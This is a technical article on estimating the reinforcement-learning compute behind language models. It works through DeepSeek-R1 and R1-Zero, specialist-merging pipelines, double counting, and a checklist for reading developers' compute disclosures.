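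Software also affects how many GPU-hours a given number of operations takes, as the halved GPU-hours in ThunderSync show. It can also affect which recipes a team compares. Khatri and colleagues replaced DAPO's dynamic sampling with a larger batch because, in their software, dynamic sampling would have left some generators waiting for others.

The same number of GPU-hours can therefore represent very different amounts of work. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also took about 100,000 GPU-hours, but on H800s, whose peak speed is about 40% of a GB200's. To make such figures comparable, developers would have to name the chip and report how many tokens the policy generated and how many it trained on.

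## Pipelines with several stages, and the experiments behind them

The formula for an RL stage gives the compute of one run. A released model usually depends on several runs, including some that trained other models whose answers became its training data. The RL compute of a model therefore depends on which runs the total includes. For DeepSeek's R1, reasonable choices give totals that differ by more than a factor of three.

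### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists the GPU time for three items and prices it at $2 per H800-hour.

| Item | H800-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Both models trained on 512 GPUs, R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80. (The supplement also gives R1's time as "about 4 days", which would make 49,000 GPU-hours.)

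R1 doesn't continue from R1-Zero's parameters. It starts from the pretrained base model of DeepSeek-V3 and goes through four steps:

1. R1-Zero writes several solutions to each of a few thousand problems. DeepSeek keeps the correct and readable ones, has DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tunes the base model on the result.
2. The fine-tuned model goes through RL on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
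3. The model from step 2 writes new solutions, and DeepSeek keeps about 600,000 correct ones. It adds about 200,000 examples of other tasks, some of them from V3's own fine-tuning data, and fine-tunes the base model on the whole set.
4. This model goes through 1,700 more steps of RL. Reward models for general tasks take part only in the last 400.

Step 3 starts again from the base model. It discards the parameters from the first RL stage and keeps only the solutions that the model generated with them.

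R1's training compute can therefore be counted as 41,000 H800-hours for its own stages, 46,000 if data creation is included, or 147,000 if R1-Zero, which wrote some of the data, is included too. Benchmark scores in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* support including R1-Zero. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 scored 59.0% after step 1, before any RL of its own. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples had apparently given R1 about 70% of the gain that took R1-Zero 101,000 GPU-hours. Some of that may come from the rewriting, or from learning the format of a worked solution, but R1-Zero's compute probably contributed a good deal.

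However, R1-Zero was a research result and a released model in its own right. Someone who lists its compute separately can reasonably list R1 at 46,000, the additional compute that R1 required. Adding 101,000 for R1-Zero to 147,000 for R1 would count R1-Zero twice.

The scores also suggest that the last RL stage is a poor measure of the compute behind R1's reasoning. R1 scored 74.0% on AIME after step 2, 78.1% after step 3 and 79.8% after step 4. The step 3 model, a base model that had only been fine-tuned on data from RL-trained models, was already within two points of the final result. Step 4 mainly improved general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

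DeepSeek doesn't report how the 41,000 hours were divided among the steps, but we can estimate it roughly. R1-Zero took about 9.7 H800-hours per step of RL, and at that rate the 1,700 steps of the last stage would take about 17,000. The fine-tuning set in step 3 has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. Two or three passes over it take 1.9–2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1,500–5,400 H800-hours at 15–35% utilisation. That leaves around 20,000 hours, most of them presumably for the first RL stage.

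The supplement's list omits the training of the two reward models. Their training data are small enough that, if both models are as large as R1, training them would have taken less than 1,000 H800-hours even at 15% utilisation, so the omission hardly matters.

The experiments before the main runs could matter much more. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using A100s, but doesn't report the GPU-hours. If that model was dense, each token used 30 billion parameters, not far below R1's 37 billion, so long experiments would have taken a lot of compute. The supplement also describes a test of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, with curves that run to 5,000 steps. The 147,000 GPU-hours exclude both this test and the experiments on the 30-billion-parameter model.

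### Specialists that developers merge into one model

R1 has one main line of training, with R1-Zero beside it, while DeepSeek's later models have many parallel lines. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) starts by training specialists, which are complete models that each focus on one domain. The domains are mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents, search agents, writing and general questions. All the specialists start from the same pretrained checkpoint and go through large-scale RL. They then generate training data for the final model. After fine-tuning on this data, the final model performs slightly below the specialists, and a further RL stage on mixed tasks closes the gap.

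DeepSeek puts its post-training budget for V3.2 at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It is unclear from the statement whether the budget includes the specialists, which may well have used more compute than the mixed stage.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced the mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation for its next generation of models. In this method, the model in training, called the student, writes a rollout. A specialist, called the teacher, computes the probability it gives each possible next token at every position in the rollout. The training software then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. DeepSeek merged more than ten teachers this way, and had trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. Under a strict definition, V4's final model has no RL stage, because all the learning from rewards took place in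 the specialists.

Similar merges have become common. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as other models whose developers use multi-teacher distillation.

A merge takes about as much compute per token as RL. A teacher of the same size runs one forward pass over each rollout, as a reference model would in GRPO, so the total is 10N per token if probabilities aren't recomputed. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) makes the same comparison and finds that a slightly larger teacher adds marginal overhead. In its test, the student learned to give shorter answers, so training steps soon became faster than with RL.

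Using more teachers doesn't necessarily require more compute. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merge of twelve specialist teachers in which each prompt goes to only one, so the teachers' compute depends on the batch size, not on the number of teachers. Assuming that all twelve process every rollout would give an estimate of 32N per token instead of 10N.

### How much the last stage leaves out

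*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, gives enough detail to compare a merge with the specialists behind it. The model is a mixture-of-experts with 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active. XPeng trains four specialists from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, then merges them by on-policy distillation.

| Stage | Steps | Prompts per step | Rollouts per prompt | Rollouts in total |
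| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code specialist | 240 | 128 | 16 | 491,520 |
| Instruction-following specialist | 480 | 128 | 16 | 983,040 |
| Mathematics specialist | 550 | 128 | 16 | 1,126,400 |
| Agent specialist | 512 | 64 | 16 | 524,288 |
| Merge | 400 | 128 | 1 | 51,200 |

The specialists wrote about 3.1 million rollouts, 61 times as many as the student did in the merge. A count that covers only the last stage would miss about 98% of the rollouts. (The share of FLOP may differ somewhat, since rollouts in different domains have different lengths.)

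The merge takes little compute because it needs only one rollout per prompt. GRPO and similar RL methods need to compare several rollouts of the same prompt, whereas a teacher provides a target for every token in a single rollout.

Omissions can also occur when a developer trains one model through a long sequence of stages. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) compares its own model, SU-01, with Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model of the same size. SU-01 has one RL stage of 200 steps, with 204,800 rollouts. Nemotron-Cascade 2 goes through RL for instruction following, several domains at once, human preferences, long contexts, code and software engineering, with a distillation stage in between. Comparing only its last RL stage with all of SU-01's RL would leave out the earlier stages. The paper compares the two recipes by numbers of samples and steps,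 which show that SU-01's is simpler but don't give a ratio of compute.

Including specialists in the count could affect a model's regulatory status. V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the pretraining formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and post-training compute equal to about 3% of pretraining would put the model above it. If all of V4's post-training took 10% of pretraining compute, the total would be 1.07 × 10²⁵, and whether it crossed the threshold could easily depend on counting the specialists. However, the European Commission allows a 30% error margin, which is larger than the whole post-training budget in this example.

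### How the same compute gets counted twice

The opposite error occurs when specialists share an ancestor. They usually do, because *MOPD* (2026) found that a merge needs teachers with the same origin to train stably. Adding up the total training compute of ten V4-Pro specialists counts the same pretraining ten times and gives about 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting each specialist only from the point where it branches off avoids this error.

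*MOPD* also reports that the method supports several rounds of training teachers and students. When the second-round teachers start from the first-round student, their training history includes the first-round teachers. Adding up each new teacher's full history would therefore count that earlier compute once per teacher. Counting each run only once, regardless of how many later models depend on it, avoids this.

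Double counting also happens across released models. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on the same 800,000 examples it used for R1. Each of these models arguably depends on all 147,000 H800-hours in the supplement's list, but a compute total for the whole family, including R1, should count those hours once, not seven times.

### Restarted and abandoned runs

Training runs also fail, or developers resume them from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the running example becomes unstable at step 740, and the developer returns to the checkpoint from step 400 and continues with different settings. The 340 discarded steps took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the example's total. A strict count of the final run excludes them because the final parameters don't depend on them, but they are still part of the GPU bill.

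Smaller interruptions occur all the time on a shared cluster. DeepSeek's scheduler can stop any job to make room for a more urgent one, so V4's rollout software records each token as the policy generates it and saves the key-value cache when the scheduler interrupts. If the hardware fails and the cache is lost, the policy processes the recorded tokens again, at 2N FLOP each, and continues from there. Restarting unfinished rollouts from scratch would waste more compute and bias the policy toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption.

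Finding out why a run failed takes further runs, which can't be detected from the released parameters. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) measured RL on DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 427 accelerator-hours per step, on 512 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. A reduced version of the model needed 12.8 accelerator-hours per step. Reproducing a failure that appears after 100 steps would therefore take about 43,000 accelerator-hours with the full model and 1,280 with the reduced one.

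Developers also run several versions of a stage and choose the best. XPeng compared nine versions of its merge, with different settings for how the student matches the teachers. If every version ran for all 400 steps, the eight rejected versions add about 410,000 rollouts, eight times as many as the selected one but far fewer than the specialists needed.

Tuning of this kind can change which method looks better. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) notes that earlier studies of merging methods don't systematically compare the methods' compute, and that it is unclear how much each study tuned the alternatives. With filtered data and sweeps over the training settings, ordinary fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy as on-policy distillation. A fair comparison would have to include the compute for those sweeps.

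### Final runs as a share of research spending

Few developers report how much compute their experiments use, but company accounts give indirect evidence. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that went to final training runs at three AI companies.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
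| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese and disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu counted the models each company released in a period shifted one quarter later than the spending, since companies spend the money before they release the models. They converted these models' training FLOP into GPU-hours and then into dollars, as described in the previous section.

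The error ranges come from repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, GPU prices and any unknown FLOP counts. Each repetition used the same utilisation setting and GPU price for all models, so errors in those assumptions don't average out across models.

The biggest uncertainty for MiniMax is the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which is estimated at between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. At the upper end, that model would account for 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is probably too low, because the total R&D spending used to calculate it still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers fees for outside computing services but not hardware the company owns.

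Despite these uncertainties, final runs probably took a minority of the spending at all three companies. Their share of the FLOP is less clear. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use hardware less fully than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. If final runs take 10% of the spending and reach twice the utilisation of everything else, they perform about 18% of the FLOP.

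The study also can't show how much of the remaining spending went to RL experiments. The companies disclose one sum for all R&D compute, which includes pretraining experiments, synthetic data, video work and unreleased models. The estimates for final runs also combine pretraining and post-training. Training specialist models may count as part of the final run or the remaining spending, depending on whether the FLOP estimate for the released model includes it.

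The final run's share of total compute could be very different in RL than in pretraining, so it would be a mistake to estimate that DeepSeek used 410,000 H800-hours on RL research by assuming that R1's 41,000 were 10% of the total. In the ScaleRL study, the longest run took about a quarter of the GPU-hours, but the purpose was to study scaling, not to develop a product.

### Four places to draw the boundary

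The table applies four boundaries to R1 and to XPeng's model. Both columns leave out the pretraining of the base model.

| Boundary | R1, H800-hours | XPeng's model, rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The last RL stage | about 17,000 | none, or 51,200 if the merge counts as RL |
| All stages of the final run | 41,000 | 51,200 |
| Everything whose outputs the model used | 147,000 | 3.2 million |
| All experiments | unknown, above 147,000 | unknown, probably at least 3.6 million |

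Counting only the last RL stage measures the compute needed to repeat that stage from the checkpoint before it. This is useful for comparing two RL methods that start from the same model, but it is a poor measure of how much RL contributed to a model's abilities, as R1's scores show.

The total for all stages of the final run is the compute a developer would need to produce the released model if they already had the training data. R1's figure doesn't fit this boundary perfectly, because DeepSeek appears to include the first RL stage in the 41,000 hours, although the final model inherits only data from it. Without that stage, the figure would be closer to 20,000 hours.

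For comparing RL with pretraining, or for a regulator who uses compute as a proxy for capability, it is probably best to count the compute behind everything whose outputs the model used. That is roughly the compute needed to rebuild the model from its pretrained base by a known recipe, and a developer can't lower the total by moving RL from the final model into specialists. But tracing every model that contributed data would soon take in much of the industry. XPeng's fine-tuning data, for example, come partly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has specialists of its own. One reasonable limit is to count the generation of training data regardless of whose model produced it, but to count a model's training only if the developer made that model in the same project. R1's total would then include R1-Zero but not the post-training of DeepSeek-V3.

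The widest boundary includes all experiments, so it measures the compute used to find a recipe. Forecasters need this total to judge how much compute an AI company requires to keep making progress. Denain and Wu note that a company that learns from others which ideas work can skip much of the exploration, so the total overstates what a competitor would need. Experiments for one generation of models often benefit the next, so it makes more sense to count this compute by company and year than by model.

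## A worked reconstruction: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is a good test of the method because an outside group, Epoch AI, estimated its compute before DeepSeek disclosed the settings. Epoch published its estimate soon after the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which didn't give the batch size, so Epoch had to guess it. The *Nature* version, published in September 2025, supplied most of the missing numbers. Based on those numbers, Epoch's estimate was roughly 50 to 100 times too high in FLOP, but only about five times too high in dollars.

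### The estimate from early 2025

Epoch AI took two numbers from charts in DeepSeek's paper: about 8,000 training steps and an average of about 4,000 tokens per rollout. It borrowed the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work and assumed that each step used 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each. That gives

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² tokens.

At 8 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, the total is about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 6.1 × 10²³, and the difference is presumably due to rounding. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, so by this estimate RL used nearly 20% as much compute as pretraining.

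To convert FLOP to dollars, Epoch AI assumed that RL used the hardware as fully as pretraining. It estimated that pretraining ran at 23% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed, which it took to be 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, R1-Zero would need about 490,000 H800-hours, or roughly $1 million at $2 per hour.

Epoch AI named the batch size as the largest source of uncertainty and suggested 512 questions per step as a plausible alternative, which would halve the result. It also made two sanity checks:

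- At DeepSeek's prices for API users, writing 2 trillion tokens would cost between $600,000 and $2.2 million, which is close to the $1 million estimate.
- Writing 8,000 rollouts of 4,000 tokens one after another, at the 50 tokens per second at which DeepSeek served R1, would take 7 to 8 days, a reasonable length for a training run.

Neither check could reveal a wrong batch size. The first takes the 2 trillion tokens as given, so it tests the compute per token but not the number of tokens. The second doesn't involve the batch size, because the policy generates all the rollouts in a batch in parallel.

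### The settings DeepSeek disclosed

According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. The policy generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, and the software split them into 16 batches of 512 and trained on each once. The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800s.

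The policy therefore wrote 10,400 × 512 ≈ 5.3 million rollouts.

| | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's settings | Estimate ÷ settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |

The batch size accounts for the whole error. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 rollouts per step, which is 128 times the actual number. It also assumed too few steps, which offset a little of the overestimate.

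The mistake may have come from the term "training batch size", which can mean a number of questions or a number of rollouts. The earlier work gives it as 1,024 without saying which. The R1 paper counts rollouts, giving a batch size of 512 for 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. If the 1,024 also counted rollouts, each step in the earlier work used 16 questions with 64 rollouts each. With that batch size, Epoch AI's method would have given 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is within the range that DeepSeek's actual settings imply.

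### Does a step mean an update or a round?

The 5.3 million figure assumes that a step is one parameter update. If a step were instead a full round, in which the policy generates 8,192 rollouts and is then trained on all of them, the total would be 16 times as large.

A figure caption in the *Nature* paper resolves this by defining a training step as a single policy update. The run therefore consisted of 650 rounds, averaging about 18 minutes each over 198 hours.

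This fits the time it takes to generate long rollouts. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout that reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. With 10,400 rounds, each round would have lasted only 69 seconds, less than the 80 seconds that even a 4,000-token rollout takes at that speed. DeepSeek used speculative decoding to finish the longest rollouts sooner, but a 69-second round would also have had to include 16 updates.

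The number of questions fits less well. At 32 questions per step, the run drew 332,800 questions. The paper's supplement lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic). The run would therefore have made about 4.2 passes through the prompts, but DeepSeek reports 1.6. If each step were a full round, it would have made about 67 passes, so the prompt count also favours counting steps as updates, although 4.2 is still 2.6 times the reported figure.

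R1-Zero may have trained on more prompts than the supplement lists, which wouldn't change the compute estimate. But if the 80,000 prompts and the 1.6 passes are both right, then the number of steps or the batch size is wrong, the policy generated only about 2 million rollouts, and all the FLOP figures below are 2.6 times too high.

Other papers define a step differently. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), a step is one round of 4,096 rollouts followed by eight updates, so its 400 steps contain 3,200 updates. Applying DeepSeek's definition to that paper would miss seven eighths of the rollouts. A step in the running example from the earlier sections is also one round. Each round has 512 questions and 16 rollouts per question, as in R1-Zero, but the example has 1,000 rounds and R1-Zero has 650.

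### How long the rollouts were

DeepSeek shows the average rollout length only as a curve. Epoch AI read its average of 4,000 tokens from the version of that curve in the January paper.

That average is probably too low for the full run of 10,400 steps. DeepSeek reports that response length and performance jumped when it raised the length limit at step 8,200. If the first 8,200 steps averaged 4,000 tokens, the overall average depends on the average for the last 2,200 steps as follows.

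| Average over the last 2,200 steps | Average over the whole run |
| --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 4,800 tokens |
| 11,000 tokens | 5,500 tokens |
| 20,000 tokens | 7,400 tokens |

ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI models on visual puzzles, found that the finished R1-Zero used an average of 11,000 tokens on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. This is a rough guide to response length late in training, but the match may be poor because the puzzles differ from the questions R1-Zero trained on. For the whole run, 5,500 tokens seems a reasonable best guess, and a range of 4,000 to 8,000 should cover most of the uncertainty.

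### Counting again

The new total is between 6.3 × 10²¹ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, using Epoch AI's figure of 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI's own estimate is about 50 to 100 times higher.

The figure of 8 is itself too low because it leaves out the trainer's own forward pass. DeepSeek's system can't skip this pass, since the software shuts down the inference engine after each round and a separate training module then loads the policy. Including the forward pass raises the update from 4 to 6 FLOP.

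DeepSeek also used a reference model, which adds another 2 FLOP. The penalty for moving away from it had a weight of only 0.001, but the size of the weight doesn't affect the amount of computation. Generating the responses probably took somewhat less than the 4 FLOP that Epoch AI assumed. The total is therefore about 11 or 12 FLOP, or up to 14 if the trainer also recomputed token probabilities before the update. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether it did.

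The other terms of the complete formula are easy to fill in for R1-Zero:

- The critic term is zero because GRPO doesn't use one.
- Scoring takes no model FLOP because all the rewards came from rules.
- The trained fraction is 1, since 16 batches of 512 use up all 8,192 rollouts.
- Prompts can be left out, because they average 122 tokens in mathematics, 161 in science and about 420 in logic.

| Average rollout | Tokens written | FLOP at 8 per parameter and token | FLOP at 11–14 |
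| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.9–1.1 × 10²² |
| 5,500 tokens | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 1.2–1.5 × 10²² |
| 8,000 tokens | 4.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.7–2.2 × 10²² |

The best guess is therefore 1.2–1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Correcting the FLOP per token raises the total by up to 75%, which is small compared with the error in the batch size.

### Why the dollar estimate was closer

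At the H800's peak 16-bit speed, 101,000 GPU-hours could perform 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. R1-Zero's utilisation was therefore about 2–4% if we count 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and 3–4% for the best guess.

Such low utilisation is unsurprising because, with 8,192 rollouts on 512 GPUs, each GPU had only 16 to generate. At 50 tokens per second per rollout, each GPU generates 800 tokens per second, which uses about 6% of its peak speed, excluding attention. Utilisation then fell as the shorter rollouts finished. A 5,500-token rollout takes less than two minutes, while the longest can take 11 minutes under the original length limit and 22 under the later one.

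If the longest rollout in every round had reached the length limit, generating rollouts would have taken 143 of the 198 hours, or 72%. That is within the range that Qin and colleagues measured at Moonshot AI. This share is probably too high for the early rounds, when rollouts were shorter.

Epoch AI's two errors partly cancelled out. It assumed about 100 times too many rollouts, but it also assumed that the GPUs would work about ten times as efficiently as they did. DeepSeek puts the run's cost at $202,000, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate.

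Epoch AI had also calculated that utilisation would have to be about 5% for RL to cost as much as pretraining, and it dismissed such low figures as unrealistic. Actual utilisation, measured against the same 8-bit peak, was only 2–3%. Epoch AI was still right that RL cost much less than pretraining, because the policy generated so few tokens.

The estimated duration was even closer, at 7 to 8 days compared with the actual 8.25, but this was largely a coincidence. Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 2,048 GPUs and 8,000 rounds of short rollouts, whereas DeepSeek used 512 GPUs and 650 rounds, each of which could not end until its longest rollouts finished.

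### How to catch such an error

The reported GPU-hours rule out the early estimate. Even at Epoch AI's figure for 8-bit peak speed, 101,000 H800-hours would yield only 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the estimated 6.1 × 10²³. This comparison is worth making first whenever a developer publishes its GPU-hours, but DeepSeek hadn't yet published its own in January.

Without GPU-hours, a stricter time check would have helped a little. A round isn't over until its longest rollout is finished, so the check should use the length of the longest rollout instead of the average. If the longest reached 32,768 tokens, 8,000 rounds would take about two months. That would have cast doubt on the assumption of one update per round, though it wouldn't have revealed the batch size.

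It is risky to accept a count just because it implies a normal-looking utilisation. Two mistaken ways of using DeepSeek's settings give figures that look more normal than the correct one, assuming 4,000 tokens per rollout:

| Calculation | FLOP | Utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step is one update | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 2% |
| One step is a full round | 1.0 × 10²³ | 28% |
| Each of a round's 16 updates processes all 8,192 rollouts | 7.7 × 10²² | 21% |

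The last row comes from putting the settings into Epoch AI's formula. Someone who expects RL to use hardware about as efficiently as pretraining would probably prefer either of the wrong answers to the correct one.

When the GPU-hours are known but the number of tokens isn't, the assumed utilisation determines the estimate. Denain and Wu's appendix assumes 1–10%, which gives 0.4–3.6 × 10²² FLOP for R1-Zero. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1.1 × 10²², is close to the best guess. Their main text assumes 5–20%, which gives 1.8–7.2 × 10²² FLOP, and this is too high unless the rollouts were unusually long. R1-Zero therefore further supports the 1–10% range, at least for runs that wait for every rollout to finish.

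In its original estimate, Epoch AI correctly identified the batch size as its weakest assumption, but the alternative it considered changed the result by only a factor of two. When a paper doesn't state the number of rollouts per step, an error range of two orders of magnitude is probably more realistic.

### RL's share of pretraining compute

The different counts lead to very different answers about how much RL contributed relative to the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3.

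| Count | Unit | RL share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's estimate | FLOP or dollars | about 19% |
| Khatri and colleagues | GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek's settings, 8 FLOP per parameter and token | FLOP | 0.2–0.4% |
| DeepSeek's settings, 11–14 FLOP per parameter and token | FLOP | 0.3–0.7% |

Khatri and colleagues describe their figure as a share of "pre-training compute" without naming the unit. The figure is the ratio of R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours to the about 2.66 million used for pretraining. Reading it as a share of FLOP would give 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero, eight to ten times the best guess.

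This share and the shares based on DeepSeek's settings can both be right, because this one measures GPU-hours and the others measure FLOP. Pretraining reached about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, roughly ten times R1-Zero's utilisation, so each GPU performed about ten times as many operations per hour in pretraining as in RL. The share of GPU-hours is the better guide to what RL cost DeepSeek. The share of FLOP is the right measure for a regulatory threshold, and by that measure R1-Zero's RL added less than 1% to the model's training compute.

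The choice of unit also affects forecasts of when RL will catch up with pretraining. RL compute would have to grow about 27-fold from R1-Zero's level to match V3's pretraining in GPU-hours, but more than 200-fold to match it in FLOP.

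## What other open-weight models disclose about their RL compute

Companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish technical reports as well. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero contains nearly everything needed to calculate the RL compute. Other reports often contain only half of this information, such as GPU-hours without tokens, or a batch size without the number of steps.

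### A procedure for reading a report

1. Establish which runs each figure covers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of RL for code, lists 67,584 H100-hours for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, but that is the total for six runs with different settings. One run took about 11,300.
2. Find the number of steps, prompts per step and rollouts per prompt, and multiply them. To check what a step is, divide the run's duration by the number of steps. The run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* made 8,000 steps in 44 hours, or one every 20 seconds. That is too short to write a batch of long answers from start to finish, so either each round of generation feeds several steps or generation runs alongside training.
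3. Find the average rollout length over the whole run, including prompts and tool outputs.
4. Find the number of passes over each rollout, and look for a reference model, a critic, a judge and recomputed probabilities. These determine the FLOP per token, which is between 8N and 12N for most versions of GRPO that train once on each rollout.
5. Find out whether the batch size counts rollouts before or after filtering.
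6. Find the hardware time, the type of chip and the numerical precision.
7. Calculate the FLOP from the tokens, then separately from the GPU-hours at 1–10% utilisation, the range in the appendix by Denain and Wu. If the results are far apart, one of the readings is probably wrong.
8. State a range and its unit, and name the pretraining figure used for any comparison.

Many reports disclose enough for only one of the two calculations in step 7. GPU-hours alone give a range that spans a factor of ten. Training settings alone can give a narrower range, since the FLOP per token usually varies by a factor of only about 1.5, but one missing setting can make it impossible to calculate a total.

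When answers are long, the formula for standard attention also overstates the compute of several recent models, whose attention designs need less. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax describes a model that uses standard attention in only one of every eight layers and needs about a quarter of R1's FLOP to write 100,000 tokens. In DeepSeek-V3.2, each token attends to 2,048 selected earlier tokens, although a smaller component still scans all earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute per token, even though it has more active parameters.

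### Two early cases

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the RL compute of two open models, one from GPU-hours and one from training settings.

Nvidia disclosed that the reasoning RL for the 253-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and estimated 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but noted that utilisation could differ for RL. At 5% utilisation, the same hours give 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth as much, and the 1–10% range gives 0.5–5 × 10²² FLOP.

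Nvidia developed the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. RL therefore used 0.4% as many FLOP as pretraining if it ran at 30% utilisation, or 0.06% at 5%. The ratio in GPU-hours is probably close to 0.4%, since pretraining would have taken about 32 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation, compared with 140,000 for RL.

Epoch AI cited DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra as two models whose reasoning stage took more than 10²³ FLOP. Neither example is well supported, because DeepSeek's settings imply about 10²² FLOP for R1-Zero, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra would have needed about 20% utilisation to reach 10²³.

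For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, the settings were available. The RL stage had 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, or 46,080 rollouts altogether. Epoch AI took an average of 10,000 tokens from the midpoint of a chart, which gives about 460 million tokens, and applied the pretraining formula:

6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × (4.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

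This estimate leaves out the compute for generating the rollouts. Including it raises the total to 5.2 × 10¹⁹, and adding a reference model and recomputed probabilities would raise it to 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Both totals are below Epoch AI's upper bound of 10²⁰, which Epoch put at less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. The rollout length is the weaker assumption, because the middle of a chart may not be the average. But even if rollouts were twice as long, this would be a tiny run, with less than a hundredth as many rollouts as R1-Zero.

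### MiniMax-M1: hardware time without tokens

MiniMax trained M1 with RL on 512 H800s for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, and put the rental cost at $534,700. At $2 per GPU-hour, that amount would rent about 267,000 GPU-hours, which is within 4% of the first figure. M1's RL training took about 2.6 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, also on H800s.

At 1–10% utilisation, 258,000 H800-hours give 0.9–9.2 × 10²² FLOP. The report's sections on RL contain neither the number of steps nor the average length, so a count from tokens can't narrow this range. They do contain several details that such a count would need:

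- M1 has 456 billion parameters, of which each token uses 45.9 billion.
- The method has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that term is zero.
- It uses dynamic sampling, so the policy writes more rollouts than it trains on.
- A generative reward model scores the general tasks, which make up about 25,000 of some 160,000 training problems.
- The length limit started at 40,000 tokens and rose in five stages to 80,000.
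- The software stops a rollout after 3,000 consecutive tokens that the policy each gave a probability above 0.99, because such text is almost always a loop.

The last rule saves compute, and it also makes the length limit a poorer guide to the length of the longest rollouts.

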